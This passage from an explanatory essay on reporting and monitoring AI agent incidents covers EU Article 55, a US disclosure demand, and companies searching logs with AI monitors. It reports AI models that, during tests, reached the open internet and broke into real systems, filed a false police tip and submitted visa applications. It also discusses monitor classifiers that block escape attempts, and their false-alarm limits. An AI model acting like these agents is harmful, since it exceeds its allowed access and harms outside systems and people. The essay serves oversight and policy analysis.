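The Medicare breach and the false tip might not have qualified even if they had happened in Europe, and a wasted lorry trip certainly wouldn't. Ten thousand wasted trips might cost a great deal in total, but each firm would see only its own small loss.

Article 55 has another gap when two agents fail jointly. The duty to report falls on the underlying model's developer, while the haulage firm and the warehouse are customers, or customers of customers. The developer may never hear about the closed gate. If it does, it will look for a malfunction in its own model and may not find one. Unlike the American crash order, Article 55 doesn't ensure that both sides of such a failure submit reports that somebody can compare.

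The US government added a broader demand on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes officials telling all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The officials called this "not optional" but didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Rep. Casar's office also wrote to Anthropic to ask when the company's own rules require it to tell the government and the people affected.

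A duty to report immediately shortens only the delay between a company discovering a failure and reporting it. It could have saved at least four weeks in the Medicare case. In Philadelphia it would have saved a week or two at most, because Anthropic didn't discover the tip until late September. The State Department waited longer. It learned from Anthropic in October that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August.

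### Can logs and AI monitors notice more than the police did?

However, a developer can keep a record of everything its agents do, including the failures that harmed nobody, and AI can read far more of it than people could. Both companies found their incidents by searching old records. Police can't search back months later for a near miss on the road, and in the 1920s many American states didn't even collect crash data systematically.

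The evidence for this is already fairly strong. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems, according to Fortune (2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic later searched much more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces all four cases to tests built by one outside partner. Somebody had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation.

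Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms when searching on this scale. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would raise about 48,000 false alarms in 481 million transcripts, with the four real cases among them. A person who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. A second AI model could check the alarms first, but it might dismiss a real case, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor.

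A search also finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, so it couldn't have found the false murder tip, which came from a different kind of task. The companies have published how many failures their searches found, but nobody knows how many more are still in the records.

Monitoring can also stop a suspicious action before it happens, much as braking can prevent a crash. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones, which checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This substitutes for some human mediation. But ending a task is safer in a test than in the middle of a deal, where another company's agent may be left waiting, like traffic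 behind a stopped robotaxi.

So far these searches have found little about failures between agents. Anthropic reports that each of its cybersecurity incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence. The best sign that logs could explain a joint failure is that the *CooperBench* experiment could identify what had gone wrong between two agents because it had the records of both.

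A simple program with access to both logs could easily find the mistake at the loading bay by searching for requests that one side recorded as accepted and the other as dropped. Run every night, it could catch the mismatch after one wasted trip, long before a lorry driver complained. But the two firms would first have to agree to share their records. After a car crash, insurers have a reason to compare the two accounts because they have to settle who pays. One missed loading slot may cost too little to give anyone a reason to do the same.
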